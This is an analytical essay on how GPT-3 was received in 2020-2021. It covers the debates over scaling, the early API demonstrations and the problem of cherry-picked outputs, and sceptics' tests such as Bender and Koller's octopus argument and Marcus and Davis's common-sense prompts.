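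Jones then considered the obstacles a company might face. A model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and he thought the world's 130 million books alone contained more words than that. Connecting 500,000 processors instead of 500 might be hard, but he admitted he did not know enough to judge. GPT-3 had used the equivalent of about 1% of one quarter's sales by Nvidia's data-centre division, so several projects a hundred times larger could exhaust the supply of chips. Running the finished model might cost $2 a page, still cheap compared with a human writer.

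Jones passed too quickly over a limit in the scaling-law papers, according to which the formulas would break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days. He noted that this was far short of what the companies could afford, but it was also less than three times what OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. If the formulas failed there, the case for spending a hundred times as much would fail too. Jones suspected that he had misunderstood the papers and moved on.

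In the comments, one reader asked why Google, which had invented the transformer and had capable researchers, had not already built such a model. The reader suggested that GPT-3 added little evidence for scaling beyond GPT-2, or that Google had a large model and was keeping it secret. Branwen replied that Google had no such model because its researchers did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's did. He thought that Google Brain was too concerned with practical products, and that DeepMind, also owned by Google's parent company, expected to build intelligence by developing a new algorithm for each part of the brain. In his view, OpenAI had bet on scale because it had less money and could not win DeepMind's way. He said that rivals could copy OpenAI whenever they liked but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

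Branwen included a longer version of this reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and kept updating it. On 26 October 2020 he noted that in the 152 days since the paper, no other model had come near GPT-3 or even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. He did not count sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each input. The lack of comparable models was weak evidence for his explanation, though the explanation may be right. Five months is a short time in which to plan, pay for, train and announce a very large model. A company can also decline for financial reasons, and another commenter asked whether the extra performance would earn back its cost before competitors caught up.

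Branwen's argument seems to have spread quickly. One participant in the thread wrote that the phrase "AI anxiety" first appears in their diary on 3 June 2020, beside a link to his May newsletter. The diary entry came six days after the paper and eight days before outsiders could use GPT-3.

### A disappointed enthusiast returns

nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in May 2020, drafted a much fuller reply in July 2021. He never finished it, and published it that November with notes on what he no longer believed. Signing himself nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, he placed himself between people who were frightened of language models and people who shrugged at them. He thought that the new models were a huge advance over earlier ones, but that the smallest of them had already made most of it. Larger ones mainly made the same abilities more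 reliable.

He began by setting out the enthusiasts' case, which he attributed to Branwen among others, in four claims:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss, and someone will pay for them.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss is falling fast enough for the next few enlargements to make models noticeably more intelligent.

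He accepted all of these except the claim about speed. If real intelligence required a hundred further tenfold increases in scale, the other claims could be true and still not matter in practice. Enthusiasts expected it sooner because they believed GPT-3 was already more intelligent than GPT-2, so he asked how anyone knew that.

His main complaint was about prompts. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, but a language model has no such incentive to show what it can do. OpenAI trained it only to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so a poor result may mean that the prompt did not make the task clear. Unclear prompts lead researchers to underestimate what any one model can do, but nostalgebraist pointed out that they also lead researchers to overestimate the benefit of size. Larger models are better both at doing a task and at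 working out from the prompt which task it is, and a test score combines the two.

Fine-tuning is closer to putting food in the maze, and the far smaller BERT-Large had nearly matched GPT-3 when fine-tuned. nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores indicated, or its extra parameters had helped remarkably little. He first wrote that nobody knew which, but withdrew this in November 2021 because a paper from that March had described an automatic way to tune prompts that made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He still knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

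He also drew on experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, who had tried to reproduce OpenAI's translation results. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation, and instead repeated the French sentence or started a new line. Examples raised the average score largely by preventing these failures. This confirmed to nostalgebraist that GPT-3 could already translate French and that the examples only indicated that the task was translation.

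He next argued from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% reduces the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model most for improving where it is weakest, and he inferred that it would become passable at everything before it excelled at anything. Abilities should then grow gradually with size, without understanding suddenly appearing at some point. This argument leaves out how often each kind of text occurs. Improving at a skill that only one document in a million requires barely lowers the average loss, even if the model is very bad at it, so the model could well learn that skill late.

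He knew of one exception, arithmetic, and by November he had learned of more. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of tests, had been presented in May 2021 and included two examples of tasks that improved smoothly and two that improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

Much of the rest of the essay draws on his own experience. His Tumblr bot had written 80,138 posts, and he had moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with 1.5, 2.7 and 6.1 billion. He barely noticed each change and could not name anything specific that the bot had learned. The larger models just wrote for longer before producing something no person would write. He quoted a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, after which the text becomes a cheerful review recommending the film for its humour. He predicted that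 GPT-4 would make such mistakes a little less often.

Branwen and others had measured progress by how many samples they had to read to find a good one. For poems, Branwen had needed 50 to 100 from GPT-2 and only three to five from GPT-3. nostalgebraist did not dispute the improvement, but replied that two students can get half the questions on a mathematics test wrong in different ways. One may have learned only half the syllabus, while the other gets random questions wrong for no reason anyone can find. He thought language models of every size resembled the second student.

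OpenAI researchers had reported that a model with 100 million parameters gave George Washington as the name of every American president, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to get the order of presidents right. In a small experiment, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The smaller models often had the right name among their ten likeliest continuations even when it was not their first choice. The knowledge had apparently grown gradually with model size, and the improvement looked sudden because the test counted only first answers.

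janus praised the essay but thought that gradual improvement could still have sudden effects. Suppose that a task takes 100 tokens and any wrong one ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete the task about three times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. nostalgebraist had not considered this and thought it might explain arithmetic. He answered that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps but improves smoothly, perhaps because an odd word seldom ruins a paragraph. Both were right about different tasks, and janus's are the commercially important ones, since a program or a calculation with one wrong step is often worthless.

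### Trends and shocks

In November 2021, the same disagreement came up in a debate about whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected gradual progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, did not. Christiano wrote that GPT-3 fitted his expectations far better than Yudkowsky's. Another commenter supported him with a graph showing GPT-3's result on Penn Treebank only a year or two ahead of the existing trend, and suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing the model.

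Branwen objected strongly. He wrote that OpenAI had hardly marketed the paper, and that it mattered because it showed that the trend continued, "in a way that shocked pretty much everyone" who had written off simple scaling. He argued that trends continue until they stop, so it is uninformative to say afterwards that one continued. He added that nobody can tell from a Penn Treebank score which abilities a model will have. He challenged the gradualists to link to anyone who in 2018 had predicted few-shot prompting at GPT-3's size, or to say what the best models would be able to do in November 2023.

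The commenter withdrew the word "marketing" and could not name anyone who had made such a prediction, but replied that forecasting a score is a different and easier question. Christiano agreed with Branwen that people had been legitimately surprised at how capable large models were, and thought that pessimists had weak arguments for expecting the trends to break. He disputed that researchers looked only at perplexity, saying that they also extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about.

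Christiano and Branwen agreed that the loss had followed its trend and that many people had not expected it to. They disagreed about whether the abilities that matter also follow trends that someone could have drawn beforehand, and neither had much evidence on this from before 2020. Christiano was describing in late 2021 what he would have expected earlier, and Branwen, who wrote of everyone's shock, had himself expected the curve to bend.

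### How the forecasts fared

Jones was the first to admit a mistake. Nine months after publishing his essay, he called it "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months, but thought one a hundred times larger was very unlikely in that time. He wrote that he had wrongly treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people he would have expected to do the same.

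Branwen was right that the improvement would continue and too pessimistic about who would pursue it. In the summer of 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone begin an arms race. In May 2022 he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several had built their own equivalents of GPT-3 and that Google's laboratories were prioritising scaling. He had also asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* whether people would soon be calmly discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and robotics together, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes."

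He had been wrong about how models would grow. In 2020 he expected dense models with trillions of parameters, but in 2022 he predicted that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest. He changed his view because DeepMind's research on its Chinchilla model found that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. That finding also weakens his extrapolation to a loss of 1.24, because the formula described models trained the older way.

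The 2022 review contains forecasts for the following two years, and Branwen has since added verdicts to many of them:

| Forecast in May 2022 | His later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct use of their models | "the most important wrong prediction" |
| Neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true |
| The largest image models would resist inputs designed to fool them, with no special research | Not yet proven, and researchers have mostly dropped the subject |
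| Models would be able to keep learning after their initial training | Supported by research but not used in practice |
| Sparse models might become genuinely useful | They did, in a form that hardly resembles those of 2021 |

He is assessing his own forecasts, and he chose which ones to annotate. He attributes his worst mistake to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He says it caused a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into abandoning their caution. In 2020 he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 itself as a Sputnik moment. So by the account of GPT-3's most committed advocate, the model led some laboratories to build larger ones, but their owners took fright only when a more convenient product came out two and a half years later.

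nostalgebraist's forecast has aged worse. He expected future models to be very useful but "banal", to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and to achieve little by it. Branwen's 2022 list of possible surprises included a sudden advance in automated theorem proving, and language models have since proved new theorems. That does not quite refute nostalgebraist's claim about size, because developers have also changed how they train the models and how much computation the models use in answering. It does refute his prediction about what would come of their reasoning.

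Many engineers took longer to persuade than anyone in these exchanges. In an essay from the end of 2025, which New Savanna excerpted the following month, Samuel Albanie wrote that people come to believe in the power of computation only when they are shocked by a result in a field they know too well to be easily impressed, never by hearing others discuss it. He wrote that this happened in 2025 for many senior engineers, including colleagues who had been publicly sceptical through 2023 and 2024.

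## The API and its demonstrations, summer 2020

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the paper came out, OpenAI let the first outsiders use GPT-3 through an API. It kept the model on its own computers, and approved users sent in text and got text back. In its announcement, *OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), the company said that people could try this "text in, text out" interface on virtually any task in English.

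### What a user could do

A user typed a prompt on a web page called the Playground, or had a program send one, and GPT-3 continued it. The user could set the length of the continuation and adjust how the system picked each token. The main setting was the temperature. At zero, the system always picked the most probable next token, which suited questions with one right answer. At higher temperatures it picked less probable tokens more often, which made stories more varied and mistakes more common. Other settings excluded the least probable tokens or discouraged repetition. The Playground could also show how probable each token and its alternatives had been.

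The announcement also offered customers the option to train the model on their own examples, but the first testers did not have that feature. *Doctor GPT-3* (2020), a newsletter article from July, listed its absence as a drawback. Most of the summer's demonstrations therefore used the same unaltered model and differed only in the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software.

OpenAI's first testers included the discussion site Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) also lists Casetext, a legal technology company, and Latitude, the maker of the text adventure game AI Dungeon. Everyone else had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI sent out invitations over the following weeks. According to Synced (2020), testing was free until mid-August, and academics had to submit a proposed use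 to join the list. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and critic of language models, had asked repeatedly for access but still had none.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Models of this size were too expensive for most organisations to run, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for spam or harassment, whereas it could not take back a published model. These are real advantages, but selling access also let OpenAI decide who could check its claims.

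Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Vanian that selling software would help the company learn how useful its technology was, and that beating academic benchmarks "was never what we cared about". Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, said that users would need "no machine learning expertise". The paper had consisted mostly of benchmarks, but the API let people without that expertise judge GPT-3 by how useful it was to them.

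### Web pages and app screens

Public interest in GPT-3 rose sharply only in mid-July, after Sharif Shameem, a web developer, posted a video on Twitter. *Doctor GPT-3* cites a graph in which Google searches for GPT-3 barely rose before the video and climbed steeply after it. By comparison, few people had discussed the GPT-3 paper on Reddit and Hacker News in May.

Shameem had built a program that used GPT-3 to write the code for a web page from a description. *MIT Technology Review*, in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020), quotes one of his prompts, "a button that looks like a watermelon". Another asked for a welcome message in large red text and a blue button for subscribing to a newsletter. Business Insider described a third, which listed a Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and produced a copy of Google's home page. The copy is weaker evidence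 of GPT-3's ability than the watermelon button, because copying Google's page is a common exercise for beginners and the training text probably contained many versions.

On 17 July Shameem tweeted that he had made a working app the same way and was "still in awe". The apps were small, such as a to-do list or a balance that went up and down at the press of a button. Gwern Branwen, who followed the demonstrations closely, wrote that the code often worked and usually needed only minor fixes when it didn't. A developer who reposted Shameem's tweet in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* (2020) found it both amazing and alarming. One of the two replies came from someone who had built web pages for eight years, had heard many times that a new tool would make the job obsolete, and was writing more code than ever.

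Business Insider reported, probably mistakenly, that Shameem had trained GPT-3 on code from sites such as GitHub. Testers could not yet train the model, and its original training text already contained a lot of code. The game programmer John Carmack called GPT-3's ability to write code an "almost accidental" discovery that gave him "a slight shiver". It was less accidental than he thought, because OpenAI had included code completion among the examples on its launch page.

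Jordan Singer saw Shameem's examples and connected GPT-3 to Figma, a program for designing app screens. Posting as jsngr (2020), he announced the result on 18 July and wrote, "This changes everything." When a user described an app in words, for example one with a camera icon, the title "Photos" and a feed of pictures, the screen appeared in Figma.

Singer explained in his newsletter, *I build my ideas #8* (2020), that GPT-3 only turned the description into a structured list that a program could read, with entries such as `{"icon": "camera"}`. His own code then laid out a phone screen, fetched sample photographs from one website and took the icons from another. He conceded on Twitter that the plug-in did more of the work "than I'd like to admit". The code relied on several assumptions about the list's contents, and he warned that not every example would work. The sample list in the newsletter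 is missing a quotation mark, so a strict program would reject it, but this may be a copying error.

Singer was impressed by how little he had to teach GPT-3. In 2018 he had made a similar plug-in with an older language service, which he had to train to recognise shapes, colours and dimensions, and which took one command at a time. GPT-3 needed only two examples before it made up a description of a new app and the list to go with it.

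### Stories, parodies and legal prose

Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, published some of the most widely shared GPT-3 writing in *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything* (2020). He asked GPT-3 for a hard-boiled detective screenplay by Raymond Chandler about Harry Potter. In the result, Harry is in a dingy office with a revolver and a photograph of a blonde, then goes out to the street and punches a man in the jaw. Sabeti also gave GPT-3 the title of a user manual for the time machine in *Back to the Future*, and it produced a list of spare parts that ended with three empty beer cans, six bobby pins and one chicken.

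The humor makes some of the errors easy to miss. The manual gives the warm-up time as about 30 minutes, then as about 15 seconds in the next sentence. An imitation of the investor Paul Graham writing about starting companies on Mars sounds much like him but includes the idea of selling water from Martian rivers, which do not exist. Sabeti wrote that about two-thirds of his examples were the best of a few tries. He also felt that he had "seen the future" and that artificial general intelligence might not be far away.

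Later that month, Sabeti repeated the exercise without picking out his favourite outputs, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). He gave GPT-3 a made-up title and author under four different opening lines and printed five stories for each. Stories introduced as award-winning had more polished prose, while those introduced as coming from a fan fiction site had simpler plots and more spelling mistakes. One would expect this from a program that predicts text, since an accurate prediction of amateur writing would reproduce its flaws. Sabeti judged the quality himself and knew which prompt each story came from. There was also still some selection, because he left out four of the 24 outputs that were not stories.

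Branwen got access in June and spent a week mainly on poems, parodies and puns. To get a parody, he often had to write its first two or three sentences himself, because GPT-3 otherwise drifted into one-line reviews of famous novels. A request for the plot of Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway could produce a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature. He called the work of finding the right words for a prompt "prompt programming". He never got a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", even after adding lines in which the hero's sword bounces off the monster, because GPT-3 kept reproducing pieces of the original. He still thought its average poem was better than those of nearly all teenage poets.

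Some of the demonstrations had obvious practical uses. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* (2020), a round-up of the first month, includes a prompt by Francis Jervis that turned plain English into legal English. Given a complaint that mould in an apartment had made the tenant sick, GPT-3 rewrote it in convincing legal language but added two claims the tenant had not made, that the mould was toxic and that the tenant could no longer work. A lawyer who filed the document without checking it would be making false allegations.

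### Lacker's questions

On 6 July, a week before Shameem's video, the developer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). A Turing test checks whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. Lacker used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions, such as who was president in 1955, and their correct answers. He then added his own questions.

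GPT-3 did well on trivia. It correctly named the city in the northwest corner of Ohio and the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. It also answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but Lacker suspected it had picked that up from some web page, so he tried comparisons that nobody would bother to write down. GPT-3 got four out of five right. Its wrong answer was that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

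GPT-3 did worst on questions that had no answer. Its answers included that the sun and a blade of grass each have one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did. Its answer for the president of the United States in 1600 was Queen Elizabeth I, which Lacker considered a good guess in a way, since she had at least been in charge of something relevant.

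It also lost track of items. When told that a box held two shoes and that someone added a pencil and took out one shoe, GPT-3 said that a shoe was left but left out the pencil. It wrote a correct line of code to reverse a list, but gave the wrong order when Lacker asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the problem was the text before the questions. All five of OpenAI's examples had sensible answers, so the most likely continuation was another confident answer. Cammarata added two examples of nonsense and an introduction telling GPT-3 to answer normal questions and to respond to nonsense with "yo be real". GPT-3 then rejected questions that it had previously answered seriously. Cammarata told Sabeti that he had not tried many prompts and might just have been lucky.

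Sabeti tested the idea with more examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero, and reported the results in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He counted whether GPT-3 treated each question as sensible or as nonsense, not whether its answer was true:

| Kind of question | Example | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---:|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Rarer or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
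| Sensible but physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |

These scores somewhat overstate how well GPT-3 did. It at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible questions beginning with "How", asked again, and counted the answer as correct. GPT-3 was also partly recognising words from the examples. When Sabeti reworded some of the nonsense examples into eight sensible questions, it rejected six of them, including why Hawaii has so many rainbows and where people learn to play the piano. He did not include these eight in his totals.

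The probabilities of rejecting and answering a question could also be close. On the bonks question, the first token of "yo be real", the reply rejecting the question, had a probability of 36%, against 17.5% for the first token of an ordinary answer. GPT-3 would therefore reject the question every time at a temperature of zero, but start with "yo" only slightly more than a third of the time at a temperature of one. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, later suspected that a similar prompt made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones.

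Cammarata's reply refuted the claim that GPT-3 could not tell nonsense from sense at all. Sabeti concluded from it that one can prove GPT-3 knows how to do something but never that it doesn't, because another prompt might work better. Branwen argued the same and said critics should try several prompts before announcing a failure. That is fair, but successes need checking too. If Sabeti had stopped before the questions about rainbows and pianos, his prompt would have looked much better than it was. The rewritten prompt was also of limited use to anyone building a product, because Cammarata knew what kind of mistake he was trying to prevent.

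### How many tries?

Most examples on Twitter came without any record of the failures. Max Woolf, a developer who had built popular tools for GPT-2, was one of the few who estimated a rate. He had both models write humorous tweets and judged that 30 to 40% of GPT-3's were usable, compared with 5 to 10% of GPT-2's. The estimate reflects his own taste in one kind of joke, but it gives an idea of how many failures people can hide by posting only the best outputs.

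If a fraction $p$ of outputs is good and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one good output in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. With the middle of each of Woolf's ranges, this gives:

| Model | Share of good outputs | At least one in 5 tries | At least one in 28 tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 35% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7.5% | 32% | 89% |

About two-thirds of what GPT-3 writes is unusable, but someone who tries it five times will usually have something to post. A more patient person could do equally well with 28 tries on GPT-2, and a reader who sees only the tweet cannot tell the difference. *Doctor GPT-3* presented two impressive passages as evidence of what GPT-3 could do, then revealed that GPT-2 had written them. Twitter users added a further round of selection by sharing the best of what many testers had posted.

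A viral example shows that GPT-3 can produce such an output with some prompt, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The strength of the evidence from one example depends on the task. A funny tweet may be luck, but luck is unlikely to produce working code for an unusual page. If an older model managed that once in 10,000 tries, it would have only a 0.05% chance of doing so in five, so a single success by GPT-3 after a few attempts would be strong evidence of an improvement.

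For a business, the failure rate matters more than the best example. Woolf thought a 60 to 70% failure rate was plainly unacceptable in a finished product, and that a programmer might as well write a piece of a web page by hand if GPT-3 needed three slow attempts to produce it. He also spent a great deal of time removing racist and sexist text from the output when he had GPT-3 imitate an edgy Twitter account.

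### Altman and Rao on the hype

Altman wrote on 19 July that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much", according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020). He called the model impressive but said that it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. *MIT Technology Review* printed his full statement, in which he also wrote that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". He was lowering expectations for the current model while raising them for later ones. He also had a commercial reason to lower them, since customers who expected too much of the product could easily be disappointed.

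Delip Rao, a machine learning researcher, thought the word "hype" was causing confusion. In *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* (Rao, 2020), he sorted the people talking about GPT-3 by whether they were playing it up or down and by how much direct knowledge they had. The knowledgeable enthusiasts included the people who built it and inventors who saw uses for it. The less knowledgeable enthusiasts included investors, people who could suddenly make things they never could before, and those he called "velvet-rope winners", who had got through the waiting list and were eager to post screenshots, even of things others had already posted many times. Rao thought the winners' posts carried little information.

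Rao took informed doubters more seriously, but explained their doubts mostly by their histories. Some had been let down by earlier promises, and others were too attached to their own work to notice a change. He admitted to a similar mistake, having failed until 2013 or 2014 to see the importance of the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. His explanation leaves little room for doubters who simply had a good argument. He had also chosen not to apply for the API, so he judged GPT-3 from his knowledge of the field and other people's results.

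Rao advised treating the videos as an upper bound on what was possible, because their makers had picked which results to show and the videos did not show the real speed. He was right about reliability, but a demonstration could also understate what the model could do, since Cammarata had improved GPT-3's answers just by rewriting the prompt. Rao did not want people to dismiss GPT-3 as hype. He thought it worked best with a person checking its output, and that it was the start of a large wave of products that learn from a few examples.

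### Why use persuaded people when tables had not

The benchmark tables in the GPT-3 paper compared GPT-3 with models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task, and GPT-3 usually lost. People who tried the API compared it with what they could have done themselves. Many would otherwise have done without, and others would have had to do a lot more work. One user, who wrote Dynamically Typed, ran a website of made-up podcast episodes and used to fine-tune GPT-2 for about half an hour for each show. With GPT-3, pasting in about 30 real episodes was enough. The benchmark scores did not measure how much work few-shot prompting would save a particular person.

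Testers could also choose their own tests. Lacker kept changing his questions until he found what GPT-3 could not do, and Singer gave it a problem he had already worked hard to solve, so both had a good idea of how difficult the task was. Most programmers learn little from an average score across dozens of unfamiliar datasets, but anyone can see whether a button looks like a watermelon. The demonstrations also persuaded people for less sound reasons. Testers remembered and shared the best outputs, and people easily mistake fluent prose for understanding.

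None of these demonstrations showed what a larger model would do. They showed little even about how much size had contributed to GPT-3's abilities, because their makers rarely ran the same prompt on smaller versions. Woolf's comparison with GPT-2 came closest, but the two models also differed in how much text they were trained on. He found GPT-3 about five times as productive, wanted to use it in his own work, and admitted that its success had discouraged him from continuing his GPT-2 projects, but he did not believe it was a new paradigm.

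## The sceptics' tests and arguments, July 2020 to March 2021

While the demonstrations were spreading, critics objected that GPT-3 did not understand language, that it lacked common sense, that enlarging language models was the wrong way to build intelligent machines, and that such models were harmful and expensive. Several critics combined a claim about GPT-3, which anyone with access could check in 2020, with a claim about what no larger model of the same kind could ever do, which nobody could test until larger models existed. Kevin Lacker's nonsense questions had tested only GPT-3.

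### Can a program learn meaning from text alone?

The most discussed argument about understanding is older than GPT-3. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, tried out their examples on GPT-2 in December 2019. They presented the finished paper in July 2020 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

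They used "form" to mean anything observable, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A language model's training text contains expressions but, in their view, not the intents paired with them.

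They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk without trouble. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similarly worded messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller thought it would fail here.

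GPT-2 failed, advising the reader to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Asked five times to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any program trained only to predict text. The claim also covered larger models, and GPT-3's arithmetic scores had disproved it by the time of the conference. When Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the sums and the bear question, it got the sums right and, after he had worked on the prompt, produced sensible advice about bears.

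Julian Michael, then a doctoral student in the field, thought in *To Dissect an Octopus* that Branwen had missed the point, because the bear stood for any new situation and GPT-3's training text probably included official advice about bears. But Michael also thought the octopus thought experiment proved less than it seemed to.

His first argument, which nostalgebraist also made, was that a wrong continuation does not show that the model lacks knowledge. People seldom write down what is obvious. "Pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk", so a model that knew all about pigs could still give a higher probability to the false statement.

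His second argument extended the octopus story. In this version, the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but it doesn't know what any of these words refer to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it a light colour, a warm one and so on. Now it can pick out lavender without ever having been shown it. Michael argued that the only acceptable answer to where it learned the word is "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender made a similar concession in the conference's online chat, writing that text contains a lot of structure and that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle use it to get a long way. If so, the dispute is about how much contact with the world the learner needs.

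The contact with the world that a model needs might be very small. Bender and Koller had said that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what running a program does. But programmers also write tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. To predict what follows `assertEquals(f(x), `, a model has to work out the value of `f(x)`. Bender and Koller answered that somebody would have to equip the model to recognise tests, which would amount to giving it some contact with the world. Michael has the stronger argument, because tests are easy to recognise by their form and completing them is part of predicting the text.

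He still found the paper valuable. A model has no built-in distinction between a fact and a claim that is common in encyclopedias, the news or American schools, so users have to specify which of these they want.

Later models have not settled Bender and Koller's main thesis. Developers now train many of them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running programs, and Bender and Koller explicitly allowed that a system might learn meaning from such additional data. A model that describes a photograph correctly in 2026 therefore does not refute them. It is also unclear whether any ability of a text-only model could. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion,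 but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can give the same reply about any other ability, which makes the thesis hard to refute but also a poor guide to what larger models will do.

### Cranberry juice and common sense

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 for mistakes. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, ran the tests for them. Marcus and Davis published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020. One prompt described someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was too wide for the living-room doorway. GPT-3 suggested removing the door, then cutting the door in half with a table saw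 and taking away the top half.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world, so "you can never really trust what it says". They also claimed that more data produces more fluent language but not "trustworthy intelligence".

Marcus and Davis put the complete results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests of about 80 different prompts. The prompts covered biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, and keeping track of people and objects. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at a more random setting that he preferred. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. The magazine article linked to the list but did not give these totals.

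They rightly called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on the game AI Dungeon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. The tests prove that GPT-3 could fail at questions any adult finds easy, but not how often it would fail at questions nobody had selected.

The six published failures were further selected from answers at two temperature settings. At the more random setting, GPT-3 had answered the table question sensibly, by taking the table apart. In the article's story about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 digressed into the history of a cremation association. At a temperature of zero, it had written that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. It failed the grape juice question at both settings.

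Marcus and Davis expected defenders to say that a better prompt would help, and they supplied one. It explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers to choose from. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, "safe". Marcus and Davis objected that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3's answers, but a weaker reason to think it lacked the knowledge, though one correct choice between two options is not much evidence that it had it.

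The grape juice prompt also reads like the start of a story. A writer who mentions that the drinker cannot smell anything is usually preparing for something bad, so even a reader who knows that grape juice is harmless could fairly predict death. Summers-Stay made a similar point when he compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he does not know. Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) later tested GPT-3 more systematically in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage*. They asked many kinds of question about a single passage and found that accuracy depended on the kind of question.

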